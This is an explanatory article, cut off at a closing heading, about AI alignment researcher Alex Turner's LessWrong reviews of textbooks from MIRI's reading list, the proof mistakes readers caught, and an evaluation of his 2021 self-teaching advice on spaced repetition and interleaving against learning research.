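# Alex Turner's textbook reviews and his lessons on self-teaching for AI alignment research

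## What were the textbook reviews, and why did Turner write them?

Alex Turner is an AI alignment researcher. In early 2018, he began teaching himself the mathematics he thought the work would require. When he finished a textbook, he posted a review of it on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence. He collected the reviews under his username, TurnTrout, in a series called *Becoming Stronger*. Fifteen of its twenty-two posts are book reviews, and the other seven cover productivity, research tactics and his later thoughts on the experience.

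AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. This is hard partly because a system can fit its training examples perfectly and still learn the wrong goal. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares describes a system trained on scenes of happy people labeled "good" and sad people labeled "bad". It might infer that humans value smiling, human-shaped things, and start building tiny animatronic ones.

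Turner had been a computer science PhD student since autumn 2016 when he became convinced that somebody had to solve the AI alignment problem and that he should try, but his preparation was thin. He had been the best math student in his high school class, but in college he wanted to learn computer science and skimmed the mathematics underneath it. He had learned to write proofs in one linear algebra course. By the time he took a class on deep learning, he had trouble remembering what an eigenvalue was (the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector without turning it).

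### The reading list

Most of the textbooks Turner reviewed early on came from a reading list kept by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, wrote the list for professionals from other fields and students who wanted to join the institute's research.

MIRI wanted to know how to build a reliable AI system in principle, before anyone worried about practical programs, and Soares described the work as closer to pure mathematics than to software engineering. One of his examples concerns an agent that is a small program running inside a larger program, its universe. Finding the agent's best action means comparing what each possible action would lead to, but the agent is deterministic and will only ever output one, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it output another.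 Soares knew of no satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals. Another problem was how a system could justifiably trust a successor more intelligent than itself, whose behaviour it could not predict in detail. MIRI studied that problem with formal proofs because it had no better method, so anyone hoping to contribute needed logic.

Soares listed the basics as set theory, computability and logic, probability theory, probabilistic inference, statistics, machine learning and artificial intelligence. Next came the research topics, mostly with papers to read. A last group of "other tools" included discrete mathematics, linear algebra, type theory, category theory and topology. He called these unnecessary for understanding MIRI's research at the time but often useful for doing something new. He asked readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away", and advised them to learn the basics,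 pick one topic and go deep rather than work through the whole list in order.

Some LessWrong users questioned the list. It replaced a broader one by Louie Helm, and when Soares posted it there as *MIRI Research Guide*, commenters noticed that it no longer included the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Soares answered that he had kept only what people needed to follow MIRI's active research. He compared that research to Claude Shannon's work in 1950, which specified how a computer could play perfect chess without needing the programming tricks of the day. One critic, who was trying to write a general AI at home, replied that real programs rely on simplifications, which could invalidate any safety guarantees derived from the ideal theory. Another commenter accepted Soares's point but worried that a group ignorant of practical AI might spend years on a framework that practitioners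 had already found to be wrong. The textbook later returned to the list, near the bottom, but the larger disagreement about the need for practical AI knowledge was not resolved.

The guide was already becoming outdated when Turner started using it. In 2016 MIRI had adopted a second agenda, focused on machine learning, which the guide mostly did not cover. In a March 2019 note, MIRI acknowledged that it had made only light updates since 2015 and pointed newcomers to other material first. By June 2022 it was hiring less and sending people elsewhere for advice on getting started. MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. It had concluded that alignment research, both its own and the field's, was moving far too slowly to prevent disaster, and it turned to informing policymakers and the public. In August 2024, Abram Demski, posting as abramdemski (2024), reported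 in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its Agent Foundations team, whose work the guide had mainly supported.

### Soares as the precedent

Soares had used the same format before Turner. In 2013, he taught himself from Helm's older list and reviewed the books as he went. He credited that list with starting him on the path to becoming a MIRI researcher, so in 2018 there was at least one visible example of someone entering the field by studying books on his own.

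Soares, posting as So8res (2013), reviewed Paul Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory* in *Book Review* on 30 September 2013, more than four years before Turner began with the same book. The review was mainly meant to help readers decide whether to buy the book. Soares listed the chapters, described his own background as moderately strong, and complained that the notation is inconsistent and that Halmos presents axioms as facts when they are tools. He then asked whether the reader should learn set theory and whether this was the right book for it, and answered "maybe" to the second question. He guessed that logic and model theory mattered more for AI research, and estimated that a reader could get through the book in a week.

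About ten weeks into this programme he wrote up what had surprised him, in *On learning difficult things*. His first piece of advice was to study with a friend. Most of the time he got stuck on something trivial, a misread word or a misremembered definition, and lost hours that another person could have saved him in seconds. The friend need not know more; it is enough that the friend makes different mistakes. (Soares had not managed to follow this advice himself.)

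The rest of his lessons came largely from one hard book, *Model Theory*, where each chapter took him three passes. On the first, he could check that each step of a proof was valid but didn't understand the overall argument. On the second, he understood what the theorems stated, but their sequence still seemed random. He didn't see why anyone would want to state those particular theorems until the third. He also found that explaining the material, even just by writing in a text file, often made exercises easy when he previously hadn't known how to approach them. And he warned against filling every hour, because his schedule had itself become stressful.

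### The books

Turner wrote fifteen reviews, listed below. All dates except the first are approximate, because LessWrong shows the age of an old post only to the nearest year. Vote scores are as of February 2026.

| Book | Subject | Review | Subject in MIRI's guide? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Naïve Set Theory* | Set theory | 28 February 2018 | Yes | 32 |
| *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* | Artificial intelligence | 2018 | Yes | 31 |
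| *Linear Algebra Done Right* | Linear algebra | 2018 | Yes | 40 |
| *All of Statistics* | Statistics | 2018 | Yes | 22 |
| *Analysis I* | Real analysis | 2018 | No | 28 |
| *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* | Learning from reward | 2018 | No | 33 |
| *Analysis II* | Real analysis | Autumn 2018 | No | 36 |
| *Computability and Logic* | Logic | 2018–19 | Yes | 42 |
| *Judgment in Managerial Decision Making* | Psychology of decisions | 2019–20 | No | 24 |
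| *Topology* | Topology | 2019–20 | Yes | 30 |
| *A First Course in Ordinary Differential Equations* | Differential equations | 2019–20 | No | 39 |
| *A Friendly Approach to Functional Analysis* | Functional analysis | 2019–20 | No | 32 |
| Euclid's *Elements* | Geometry | 2019–20 | No | 127 |
| *Modern Principles of Economics* | Economics | 2021–22 | No | 82 |
| *The Manga Guide to Physiology* | Physiology | 2024–25 | No | 27 |

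The first eight books, through *Computability and Logic*, are the core of the project. Turner got through six of them in roughly six months, alongside his coursework. He then slowed down, and from 2021 the reviews came years apart.

He called the series his journey through the MIRI research guide, which is accurate for the first four books but less so for the rest. The guide includes five of the eight core subjects and one of the seven later ones. In the autumn of 2018 he announced that E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, which Soares recommended, would come next, but the series contains no review of it.

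Real analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus, is the most telling departure from the guide, which had no heading for it. While working on linear algebra, Turner suspected it was a luxury, given how little time there might be. Two books later, he thought Terence Tao's *Analysis I* belonged near the beginning of the guide, as an introduction to proof-based mathematics. He had also asked a deep learning professor at his university whether he needed real analysis to make progress on fundamental issues in machine learning, and the professor said yes. That answer is a reasonable basis for reading Tao, but a weaker one for changing a list meant for MIRI's research, since the question was about another field.

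### What a review contained

Soares and others had already covered *Naïve Set Theory*, so in *Set Up for Success* (2018) Turner said he would skip the chapter summaries and share what he had learned. His later reviews go chapter by chapter, but he often wrote only a line or two on each and used the rest of the space for whatever had confused him.

A programmer thinks of a function as a procedure that takes an input and computes something, but in set theory a function is a fixed set of ordered pairs, each made up of an input and its output. In his first review, Turner advised readers not to waste an hour, as he evidently had, trying to work out how such a set could perform a lookup.

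His review of Tao's second volume, *Turning Up the Heat* (2018), gives a more advanced example, the function that equals 1 at every rational number between 0 and 1 and 0 at every other point. The Riemann integral, from school calculus, cuts the interval into short pieces and bounds the function from above and below on each. Every piece, however short, contains both rational and irrational numbers, so the upper total stays at 1, the lower total stays at 0, and the integral does not exist. The Lebesgue integral instead multiplies each value by the size of the set of points where the function takes that value, then adds the results. The rationals have total length zero, so the integral is 0. Turner described this as rotating the problem slightly in one's mind, and for a reader who knows only the Riemann integral, it is a good short account of why mathematicians wanted the Lebesgue integral.

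He usually included a proof of his own to mark his progress. In the same review, he shows that a polynomial can concentrate nearly all of its area in a narrow bump around zero. He uses the curve c(1 − x²)ᴺ between −1 and 1, with c chosen so that the area is exactly 1. An earlier exercise implies that c is at most √N, so at any fixed distance δ or more from zero, the curve is no higher than √N(1 − δ²)ᴺ, which shrinks to zero as N grows. The result is a step towards proving that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, finite interval as closely as one likes (the Weierstrass approximation theorem).

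Turner then said he was a big fan of Tao's two volumes but thought Tao had botched a few exercises and the section on topology. He closed by naming the next book he would study, giving some study tips, and inviting others to learn MIRI's mathematics with him.

### Why he studied, and why in public

Turner read the textbooks for the same reason he had come to alignment. He wrote in *Set Up for Success* that an intense desire to do something about humanity's precarious situation was behind every tedious assignment. In *Turning Up the Heat*, he also addressed the objection that he could learn mathematics as he needed it while working on real problems. He granted that he had made progress that way on impact measures, which are penalties meant to stop an AI agent from causing large side effects. But he replied that nobody notices the absence of a concept they have never met. If information theory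 offered a useful view of some problem and he had not studied it, he would never know what he had missed. This argument has some merit, but it supports reading any textbook and includes no rule for when to stop.

Turner also published the reviews to find company. Like Soares, he wanted it partly because he had lost an hour to a misunderstanding that another reader might have cleared up at once. He also worried that, with no mathematics degree and no teacher, he might believe he had learned the material properly and then discover at a MIRI workshop that he hadn't, so he asked readers how to guard against that.

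Turner also wrote the reviews because he thought LessWrong's critical culture intimidated newcomers, and that people in general keep quiet about confusion because admitting it feels low-status. In his deep learning class, he had asked questions when he was confused, and the other students had seemed relieved. So he deliberately wrote about his weak points in the reviews, telling readers that he had forgotten eigenvalues and how to integrate by parts. He added that this gave a somewhat distorted picture of him, since the weak points were the exception, so the reviews may overstate how much he struggled.

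The reviews drew useful comments but modest scores. *Set Up for Success* received forty comments, more than any other post in the series before 2021. One reader corrected his definition of a family of sets, others recommended books on writing proofs, and a few offered to study with him. The eight core reviews scored between 22 and 42 each, for a total of 264, while his 2021 post on what he had learned from self-teaching scored 378. The age of the posts doesn't fully explain the difference, because the review of Euclid's *Elements* scored 127 in the same period that the functional analysis review scored 32. Presumably far more people on the forum wanted to know how to study than wanted help with Tao's exercises.

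## How did he study, and how did he check his own proofs?

Turner's routine became stricter as he moved through the mathematics books. Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory* took him just over a week alongside a heavy course load. Whenever Halmos began a proof, Turner stopped to sketch his own. Sometimes he expected a short, easy proof, but Halmos's version showed him that his sketch hadn't been rigorous enough. In *Set Up for Success* he called this valuable feedback and said he would keep sketching proofs first. This is a good habit because someone who only reads finished proofs can't tell which steps they would have missed.

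The proof of Zorn's lemma gave him the most trouble. The lemma concerns a set whose elements have a ranking, though some pairs may not be comparable. If, for every chain (a subset in which any two elements can be compared), some element of the set ranks at least as high as everything in the chain, then the set has an element that no other element outranks. Turner understood the statement, knew the relevant concepts and read other versions of the proof, but still stared at it for three hours without success. He went to his classes, worked it out on the bus home, and later wrote up an outline in his own notation. Halmos was probably partly to blame, since a commenter on Soares's *Book Review* had also found that proof the trickiest part of the book.

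### From sampling exercises to doing all of them

He read *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* much faster. For the first 60% of its 1,052 pages, he studied an hour or two a day over a few weeks. Then his winter trimester ended, and he had three free days and more than 400 pages left. He planned to study for at least 30 hours, imagined how the plan might fail, and guarded against each possible failure. He took hourly exercise breaks, bought his favourite food and kept his normal sleep schedule. He finished a day early, after 24 hours of study in two days.

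He did about seven randomly chosen exercises per chapter, fewer than 200 for the whole book, leaving out the programming problems and any that looked trivial or irrelevant. When he timed himself, he found that he spent most of his exercise time rereading ideas he hadn't absorbed, so he began doing the questions straight after each section, which he estimated cut the time by 40%. Even with so few exercises, he caught a mistake in his understanding of alpha-beta pruning, a way for a game-playing program to ignore moves that cannot affect its choice. He thought he had easily understood it, but then failed to follow the actual algorithm in a practice problem.

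He did nearly all of the 561 exercises in *Linear Algebra Done Right*. He skipped problems he was confident would teach him nothing, some that needed calculus he had forgotten, and most of those in chapters 8–10, where he did a random 15% because he was learning little from each additional one. When stuck, he worked alone for 10 to 20 minutes before looking for a hint. He then asked himself what he should have noticed and where he should have looked, which he thought was more efficient than just reading a solution. He needed fewer hints as he went on, even though the problems got harder.

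When a commenter asked how long this had taken, Turner answered that he spent at most three hours on each set of about twenty exercises. That would make 84 hours for all 561, and he said his actual total was somewhat lower. He usually covered one section and its exercises per day. The commenter had spent 12 to 22 hours on the same book and had only reached the start of chapter 2, but Turner already knew the first three chapters from college.

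Turner also told the commenter that he had a proof outline within a minute for most exercises. If the outline seemed solid, he saved a great deal of time by not writing the proof down. He still checked it against solutions posted online, though he warned his readers that some of these were wrong. But an outline leaves out the details in which a proof can fail, and Turner knew he was inclined to skip them. He named impatience as his main remaining weakness. He was very careful when proving something new, but with a known result he badly wanted to take shortcuts. He blamed this habit on programming, where a rough idea of why an external library works is often enough.

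In *Into the Kiln* (2018), his review of Tao's *Analysis I*, Turner says he did every exercise without looking up solutions. If he couldn't solve a problem after half an hour, he left it and came back later, and he occasionally asked questions on Discord. He often left his phone at home and read in an empty classroom, which he suspected more than doubled what he learned per hour. Not looking up solutions made him more independent, but it meant he no longer had an answer key, as he had for linear algebra.

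He did every exercise in *Analysis II* too, and in the second half he avoided Tao's hints until he had thought for a few minutes. This took some discipline because the hints are printed with the problems, and IssaRice complained in *Reflections on working through Tao's Analysis* that they are too close to the exercises. Turner would often solve a problem, read a hint warning him about some special case, and feel a pit in his stomach before realising that he had already dealt with it. In *Turning Up the Heat*, he also gave readers a test for the quick outlines he favoured, which was whether they could write out each step formally and precisely.

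### How much he improved

In his review of the AI textbook, Turner wrote that proofs were still "inordinately difficult" for him, and resolved to make them one of his strengths by the next review. After studying linear algebra, he compared doing proofs to speaking French, which at first meant constantly looking up words, until eventually the sentences just came out. In *Into the Kiln*, he wrote that his proofs were "getting pretty good". He counted just over three months between the AI review and *Into the Kiln*, but it was probably less, since the AI review came after 28 February 2018 and a post dated 3 June already links to *Into the Kiln*.

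The evidence of Turner's progress is mostly his own account. No teacher marked his work, and no test compared his proofs before and after. His report that he used fewer hints over time is better evidence than his sense of fluency, because it describes what he did, but he didn't publish a count. He published some of his proofs, so readers could judge them, but he chose which ones to show.

His favourite proof from *Analysis I* shows that a function's slope is zero at any local maximum or minimum where the slope exists. For a maximum, Turner supposed that the slope was negative and considered points approaching from the left. The function would then have to be higher at some of those points than at the maximum, which is impossible. The argument is sound except for its first line, where Turner takes a local maximum to be at least as high as every other value of the function. It only has to be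 at least as high as the values near it. For example, x³ − 3x has a local maximum of 2 at x = −1, but equals 18 at x = 3. A reader can fix the proof by considering only nearby points, since the points in the argument get as close to the maximum as one likes. Turner chose this proof to show how far he had come, and the version on his own site has the same first line.

### Whether exercises were enough

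Two readers played down Turner's worry about judging his own rigour without a teacher. One said he would pick up the right standard by reading more textbooks. The other doubted that anyone could become very confident but wrong about mathematics without a lot of self-deception, because exercises give instant feedback.

The second commenter was confident, but made a small mistake in the same comment that called such mistakes unlikely. While explaining some mathematical jargon, they wrote that proving a set is the smallest one with some property means proving that it is a subset of every set with that property. Another reader pointed out that the set must also have the property itself. Otherwise the empty set would always be the smallest, since it is a subset of every set.

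An exercise gives feedback only if the student can tell whether the answer is right. Students can check a numerical answer against the back of the book, but they have to judge their own proof with the same understanding they used to write it.

### The convergence proof

For example, Turner's review of *Analysis I* describes how he set out to prove that a sequence of real numbers converges if it never decreases and never exceeds some bound M. A sequence converges if there is a number L such that, for any tolerance ε > 0, all the terms from some point onwards lie within ε of L.

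His idea was to fix ε and guess a value L between the first term, x₀, and M. Because the sequence never decreases, if the terms don't settle within ε of L, they must either all end up above L + ε or all stay below L − ε. He moved the guess up by ε in the first case and down by ε in the second, then repeated the argument. After enough moves, the terms would have to be above M or below x₀, which is impossible, so at some stage they must settle within ε of the guess.

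A commenter objected that Turner had proved the wrong statement. Turner had shown that for every ε there is an L that works, but convergence requires a single L that works for every ε. Turner replied that he had fixed L before doing anything with ε, and the commenter answered that Turner changed L every time he repeated the argument.

The commenter had also noticed that the proof never used completeness, the property that any non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The rationals lack this property, so the commenter suggested trying the same proof with every number assumed to be rational. The theorem is false for the rationals, so some step has to fail.

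The sequence 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, ... adds one more decimal digit of √2 each time. Every term is rational, the sequence increases, and it never exceeds 2, but it has no rational limit because √2 is irrational. Every step of Turner's argument still holds for the rationals. The guess L = 1.41 works for ε = 0.01, and L = 1.414 works for ε = 0.001. The theorem is false for the rationals, so those steps cannot prove it. Turner could have run this test himself, since he had remarked earlier in the same review that the rationals have gaps.

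He accepted that L changed, but his intuition was so strong that he wanted to save the proof. He first suggested that all the values of L must be equal, because any two of them would differ by less than the smaller of their tolerances. That is false, because in the example above 1.41 and 1.414 differ by 0.004, which is more than the smaller tolerance of 0.001. The commenter thought he probably needed a completely different idea that explained how to find the limit.

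Turner kept his idea and added a second half, which is now in the post. For each positive whole number n, let Lₙ be a guess that works for the tolerance 1/n. A term far enough along the sequence lies within 1/n of Lₙ and within 1/m of Lₘ, so the two guesses differ by less than 1/n + 1/m. The guesses therefore get arbitrarily close to one another as n and m grow, so they form a Cauchy sequence. By completeness, every Cauchy sequence of real numbers converges, so the guesses have a limit. The original terms get arbitrarily close to the guesses, and the guesses to their limit, so the original sequence converges to the same limit. The proof doesn't work over the rationals, where the claim is false, because they aren't complete.

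The repair works, except for one gap in the first half. Turner assumes only that the terms don't settle near one particular L, then repeats the argument for other values about which he has assumed nothing. Assuming at the start that no L between x₀ and M works would complete the proof. The repair is also longer than necessary. If all the late terms lie within ε of some L, they lie within 2ε of one another, so his original argument had already shown that the sequence was Cauchy. He could have finished that argument with one more sentence citing completeness. The commenter was right that the proof failed but overestimated how hard it would be to fix.

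The usual proof finds the limit first:

1. By completeness, the terms of the sequence have a least upper bound. Call it L.
2. Take any ε > 0. Since L − ε is smaller than the least upper bound, it is not an upper bound, so some term x_K is greater than L − ε.
3. The sequence never decreases and never exceeds L, so every term from x_K onwards lies between L − ε and L.

Here L is fixed before ε is chosen. The first step fails for the rational sequence above because its terms have no least upper bound among the rationals.

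### A correction that took six years

The same review has a simpler mistake that lasted much longer. Turner gave the slope of an inverse function as (f⁻¹)′(x) = 1/f′(x), and explained it by saying that run over rise is one divided by rise over run. The explanation is right, but the formula uses the slope at the wrong point. It should be (f⁻¹)′(x) = 1/f′(f⁻¹(x)). For example, if f(x) = x² for positive x, the inverse is the square root. At x = 2, f has value 4 and slope 4, so the square root has slope 1/4 at x = 4. Turner's formula uses the slope of x² at x = 4, which is 8, and gives 1/8.

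The commenter who criticised the convergence proof pointed this out in the same list of corrections. Turner mentioned in his reply that he had stayed up late writing the review, so the exchange almost certainly happened soon after he posted it, in about late May or early June 2018. He answered several other points but not this one, and the formula is still wrong in the LessWrong version. On his own site, he added a correction and credited a reader who reported the mistake on 23 November 2024.

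By then the formula had been wrong for more than six years, although someone had given him the right one almost immediately. Publishing the reviews got his work checked, but he still had to act on the comments, and the correction came in a long list, alongside typos and quibbles about wording. He could have caught the mistake himself by trying the formula on x².

### What other people supplied

Turner handled a correction to his first review more carefully. He had described a family of sets as a function from a set of labels to a Cartesian product (the collection of all ways to pick one element from each set). A reader called Dacyn explained that a family is a single element of that product, or one way of picking. For example, given the sets {cat, dog} and {tent, fire}, one family picks the cat and the fire. To test whether he had understood, Turner rewrote the definition in his own words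 instead of copying Dacyn's, and he needed more than one attempt.

Readers also caught a misunderstanding that he would have struggled to find through exercises. *Linear Algebra Done Right* mentions that no formula exists for the roots of polynomials of degree five or higher. Turner called this an "incomputability result" and was so surprised that he compared himself to his cats, who are oblivious to the true nature of the world. Two readers explained that the theorem only rules out formulas built from arithmetic and roots such as square roots and cube roots. A computer can still approximate the solutions as closely as one likes, just as it can approximate √2. Years later, after learning the theory behind the theorem, Turner returned to the comments to laugh at his 2018 self.

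Sometimes the mistake was in the textbook. Turner warned readers not to attempt exercise 17.6.3 in Tao's *Analysis II* because it was wrong. The exercise asks for a strict contraction, a function that always brings points closer together, whose slope is nonetheless 1 somewhere. A commenter offered x/(1 + x) on the interval from 0 to 1, which has slope 1 at 0. Turner replied with a proof, from a user called TheMajor, that no such function exists. Each was right under a different definition. In Turner's edition, a strict contraction had to shrink every distance by at least some fixed factor, which keeps the slope below 1 everywhere. The errata had since changed the definition to require only that distances get smaller, which the commenter's example satisfies.

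Some of the help Turner received in private came from TheMajor, whom he later thanked in particular for explanations and encouragement. At the end of his reviews, Turner invited readers to join a Discord group for people learning MIRI's mathematics. Its founder had studied much of the material alone and wanted to spare others that, though the group had been fairly quiet when Turner started. A mathematics graduate student with more than five years' experience as a teaching assistant also mentioned occasionally answering Turner's questions on Discord. Turner chose the books and set the pace himself, but he had access to people who knew the subject well. This was close to having the study partner Soares had recommended, and better in one respect, since these people could recognise mistakes that a fellow beginner might share.

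A computer can now do some of this checking. *Lean formalization of Analysis I* translates Tao's book into Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step of a proof. Rado, a blogger working through the translation, reports that it includes full proofs of the results in the text but leaves the exercises to the reader, with close to 2,000 gaps to fill. Lean would have rejected Turner's first convergence proof, because the theorem requires a single L, fixed before ε is chosen. It would have helped less with the polynomials, where the theorem was correct but Turner had misunderstood what it meant.

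## What did he say in 2021 he should have done, and is the advice sound?

In January 2021, Turner published *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, a letter of advice to people studying as he had. He thought that following it from the start might have doubled the benefit he got. The letter opens by describing how he read about a textbook a month in early 2018 and loved it, but then lost his enthusiasm. For a long time he blamed a wrist injury he got from typing up his ideas on impact measures. His wrists took two years to heal, and he became somewhat depressed.

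In late 2020 he settled on a different explanation: he had been forgetting almost everything he read. The exercises had given him implicit knowledge, such as skill at writing proofs and reading notation quickly, but he had kept very little explicit knowledge, meaning definitions and theorems he could state from memory. He estimated that he had forgotten about 95% of the content. When he went back to a graph theory textbook four months after reading a third of it, he barely remembered what he had learned. Real analysis was an exception, because he used it regularly in his research.

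His forgetting is easy to believe, but the 95% figure is an impression rather than a test result. His claim that forgetting ended his enthusiasm has weaker support. He had earlier accepted a different explanation because it felt right, and the new one also rests on introspection. By January 2021 he was again reading textbooks for about an hour a day, which he credited to finally retaining them, but his wrists would also have healed by then.

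### The integral he couldn't do

The best-documented example of Turner forgetting what he had learned is integration by parts, a school calculus method for integrating a product. In 2018 he admitted that he had forgotten it and planned to go quickly through a calculus textbook. He brushed up on calculus in spring 2019. In early 2020, an interviewer asked him to compute ∫ x log x dx. He was stumped and failed the interview, then went back to studying algebraic topology.

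The rule is ∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du. Taking u = log x and dv = x dx gives du = dx/x and v = x²/2, so

∫ x log x dx = (x²/2) log x − ∫ (x/2) dx = (x²/2) log x − x²/4 + C.

Turner said that he understood the method but couldn't remember it on the spot. A reader who hadn't used the formula in years solved the problem another way. Differentiating x² log x gives 2x log x + x, which is twice the target, x log x, plus an extra x. Halving the guess and subtracting x²/4 fixes both. This reader agreed with Turner in general, but thought that understanding more deeply what the method does would have helped more here. Turner had revised in 2019, but less than a year later he couldn't recall the method.

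### What Anki costs

His first and most important lesson was to use spaced repetition, reviewing material at growing intervals, with a flashcard program called Anki. In college, Anki had helped him learn to read 2,136 Japanese characters in 90 days, and he got an A in an upper-level French class by reviewing his cards every day and doing no other study. But he had never used it for mathematics because he had once tried and failed to memorise dozens of lines of pseudocode for a sorting algorithm.

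Anki shows the front of a card, and the user tries to recall the back and then reports how it went. If the user succeeds, the program multiplies the wait before the next review, traditionally by about 2.5, and otherwise it resets the card to a short wait. Turner said this lets people add the same number of cards every day while their average workload stays constant.

That is nearly true, though the number of daily reviews does keep growing very slowly. Suppose the first wait is one day, each wait is 2.5 times the one before, and the user never forgets anything. Each card comes up about 1, 3.5, 10, 25, 64, 162 and 406 days after the user adds it, and not again until day 1,017. Someone who adds 10 cards a day will be doing 50 reviews a day after 100 days and 70 a day after 1,000.

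Real users forget cards, which adds reviews. In *400 days in a row of spaced repetition* (2022), a blogger learning Japanese and Mandarin reports a deck of 11,892 cards and an average of 262 reviews and 25 minutes a day. The totals come to about 13 reviews per card over roughly 600 days. If the blogger added cards steadily, the ideal schedule would have required about six per card.

After 71 days of using Anki for math, Turner had about 900 cards and was spending around 30 minutes a day on them. In 2018, nearly ten thousand French cards had taken him only about 10 minutes a day, presumably because most were old and came up rarely. In a follow-up comment that appears to be his, he reports reviewing on 362 of the year's 365 days, for an average of 19 minutes. That comes to about 115 hours, though he suspected the true figure was higher. Another user thought Anki counts only the time spent looking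 at the front of a card.

Turner's average answer took about 16 seconds, so seven reviews over a thousand days would take him less than two minutes per card, or perhaps four if he sometimes forgot. He used this low figure to justify adding cards liberally, even for mathematics he would probably never use in his research. But he was adding about 13 cards a day, so his reviews grew to take half an hour a day.

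He also made his strongest recommendation after only those 71 days, which is too short to show that anyone will remember mathematics for years. The follow-up comment is good evidence that he kept up the habit, but it includes no measure of how much he remembered.

### Making the cards

Turner's early flashcards were long enough to surprise readers. One recalled dreading much smaller cards, because missing a single detail meant either repeating the whole card or accepting that the detail might never stick. Turner later called his early examples too long and recommended cloze deletions, which hide a few words of a short text for the user to fill in. But in the post he still suggests saving time by pasting in screenshots of theorems and proofs, which tends to produce dense cards like the ones he had given up.

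His other rules were meant to stop him from memorising words he didn't understand:

- Make cards only from concepts you already understand.
- For a proof, put the key idea on the card instead of the full text.
- Add several example problems to each definition, small enough to solve in your head.
- Rewrite any card you get wrong more than four times in its first week.
- Review every day, preferably at the same time.

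For instance, to learn about pseudorandom number generators (procedures that stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random), he made cards that asked him to complete short proofs. He forgave an arithmetic slip if he had done the right kind of calculation, but marked a card as failed if he had misunderstood the concept.

The example problems matter because flashcards are better suited to facts than to methods. Andy Matuschak, who designs and studies memory software, wrote 65 cards on the first 35 pages of a linear algebra textbook. In *Studying myself studying linear algebra* (2023), he says that memory systems traditionally emphasise knowledge one can state, while solving problems builds knowledge of how to do things. He was trying to make his cards teach more of the how-to knowledge, as Turner was with his short proofs. A card stating the rule for integration by parts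 might not have been enough in Turner's interview, but a card with a new integral to solve would have given him practice in using the rule.

### The research he had already cited

Turner had read a case for regular review almost three years earlier. In his linear algebra review, he said his approach to the exercises came partly from Rohrer and Pashler's *Increasing retention without increasing study time* (2007). He quoted the conclusion in their abstract that students should study until they have mastered something, but that continuing immediately afterwards is inefficient. The next sentence of the abstract is about spreading study over separate sessions, and later in the article they advise spending the time saved on material from weeks, months or even years earlier. Turner adopted the advice about mastery but overlooked the advice about returning to old material, which would have helped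 with his forgetting.

Psychologists call the extra study overlearning. In one experiment that Rohrer and Pashler describe, students learned ten words and their definitions by going through the list either five or ten times. The extra five rounds helped noticeably on a test one week later, but hardly at all after four weeks. *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention* (Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues, 2005) followed students for up to nine weeks and also found that a large early advantage shrank dramatically. Similarly, in mathematics, students who practised nine permutation problems did no better after one or four weeks than students who practised three.

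Spacing out the practice did help. In another experiment on permutations, one group did four problems in a single session, and another did two in each of two sessions a week apart. A week after the final session, the spaced group scored 74% and the other group 49%. A third group, which did only two problems in one session, scored 46%, so doing twice as many at once made almost no difference.

The overlearning results apply only partly to Turner's 561 linear algebra exercises, because the exercises were all different and, by his own account, taught him to write proofs. The spacing results are more relevant to his problem, because he moved on from each section without planning to return to it.

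Rohrer and Pashler also looked at how long the gap between two study sessions should be. In early results from about 1,300 people, the best gap was roughly 10–30% of the time from the second session to the test. By that rule, someone who wants to remember a theorem for a year should wait about five to sixteen weeks before reviewing it. Anki's intervals in the example above reach 39 and then 98 days, both within that range, but this research tested pairs of sessions, not Anki's expanding schedule.

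A more recent overview, in *Students’ Perceptions of Effective Math Learning Strategies* (2025), describes benefits from spaced mathematics practice in laboratories and classrooms, with students from primary school to college. Spaced repetition is therefore the best supported of Turner's lessons. But the evidence mostly concerns practice on particular kinds of problem, which is very different from recalling a theorem when a research problem requires it.

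### Reading several books at once

Turner's second lesson was to read several textbooks at once. He argued that mathematics builds on itself, so a new idea needs time to settle before the next chapter relies on it. He took the argument from a LessWrong user called AllAmericanBreakfast, who recommended studying calculus, linear algebra and statistics together instead of calculus alone. Another user, Qiaochu Yuan, had given Turner similar advice early on, and he had ignored it. By 2021 he was alternating between a book on quantum computation, a broad survey of higher mathematics and a very easy physics book.

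The nearest research is on interleaving, which means mixing different kinds of problem in one assignment so that students have to work out which method to use for each. The Learning Scientists' *Interleaving* (2021) describes a 2014 classroom experiment in which students scored 72% on the kinds of problem they had practised in mixed sets and 38% on the kinds they had practised one at a time. The effect appeared even though the kinds of problem were very different.

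A later and much larger trial, *A randomized controlled trial of interleaved mathematics practice* (Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues, 2020), studied 787 students in 54 classes at five schools. According to the US Institute of Education Sciences' summary, *efficacy study interleaved mathematics practice*, students who did more mixed practice scored 61% on an unannounced test, against 38% for the others. The difference was 0.83 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.97). The What Works Clearinghouse (2020), a US government service that reviews education research, found that the trial met its standards without reservations, partly because few classes dropped out.

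Other studies have found less benefit from interleaving. An early version of a meta-analysis by Brunmair and Richter, presented at conferences, found no overall effect in mathematics. The published version included more studies and found a small positive effect. Nemeth, Werker and colleagues (2019) corrected their account of the meta-analysis in *Corrigendum*, but still called the evidence inconsistent.

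Most of this work is on schoolchildren. *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics* (2021) tested the method nearer to Turner's level and found that it improved memory and problem solving.

But none of these experiments tested what Turner recommends. The students practised problems from one course after a teacher had explained the methods, while Turner was reading new material in unrelated books. Someone who opens a quantum computing book on Monday and a physics book on Tuesday doesn't have to decide which subject a problem belongs to. They also get little benefit from spacing unless a later chapter, exercise or flashcard brings back the earlier idea. Mixed problem sets spread each kind of problem over time, and a student could get more of that spacing from a single book by saving a few exercises from each chapter for later. Reading several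 books may still help with boredom, which was part of its appeal for Turner, who said he always felt he was learning something new.

### Skipping chapters and starting with easier books

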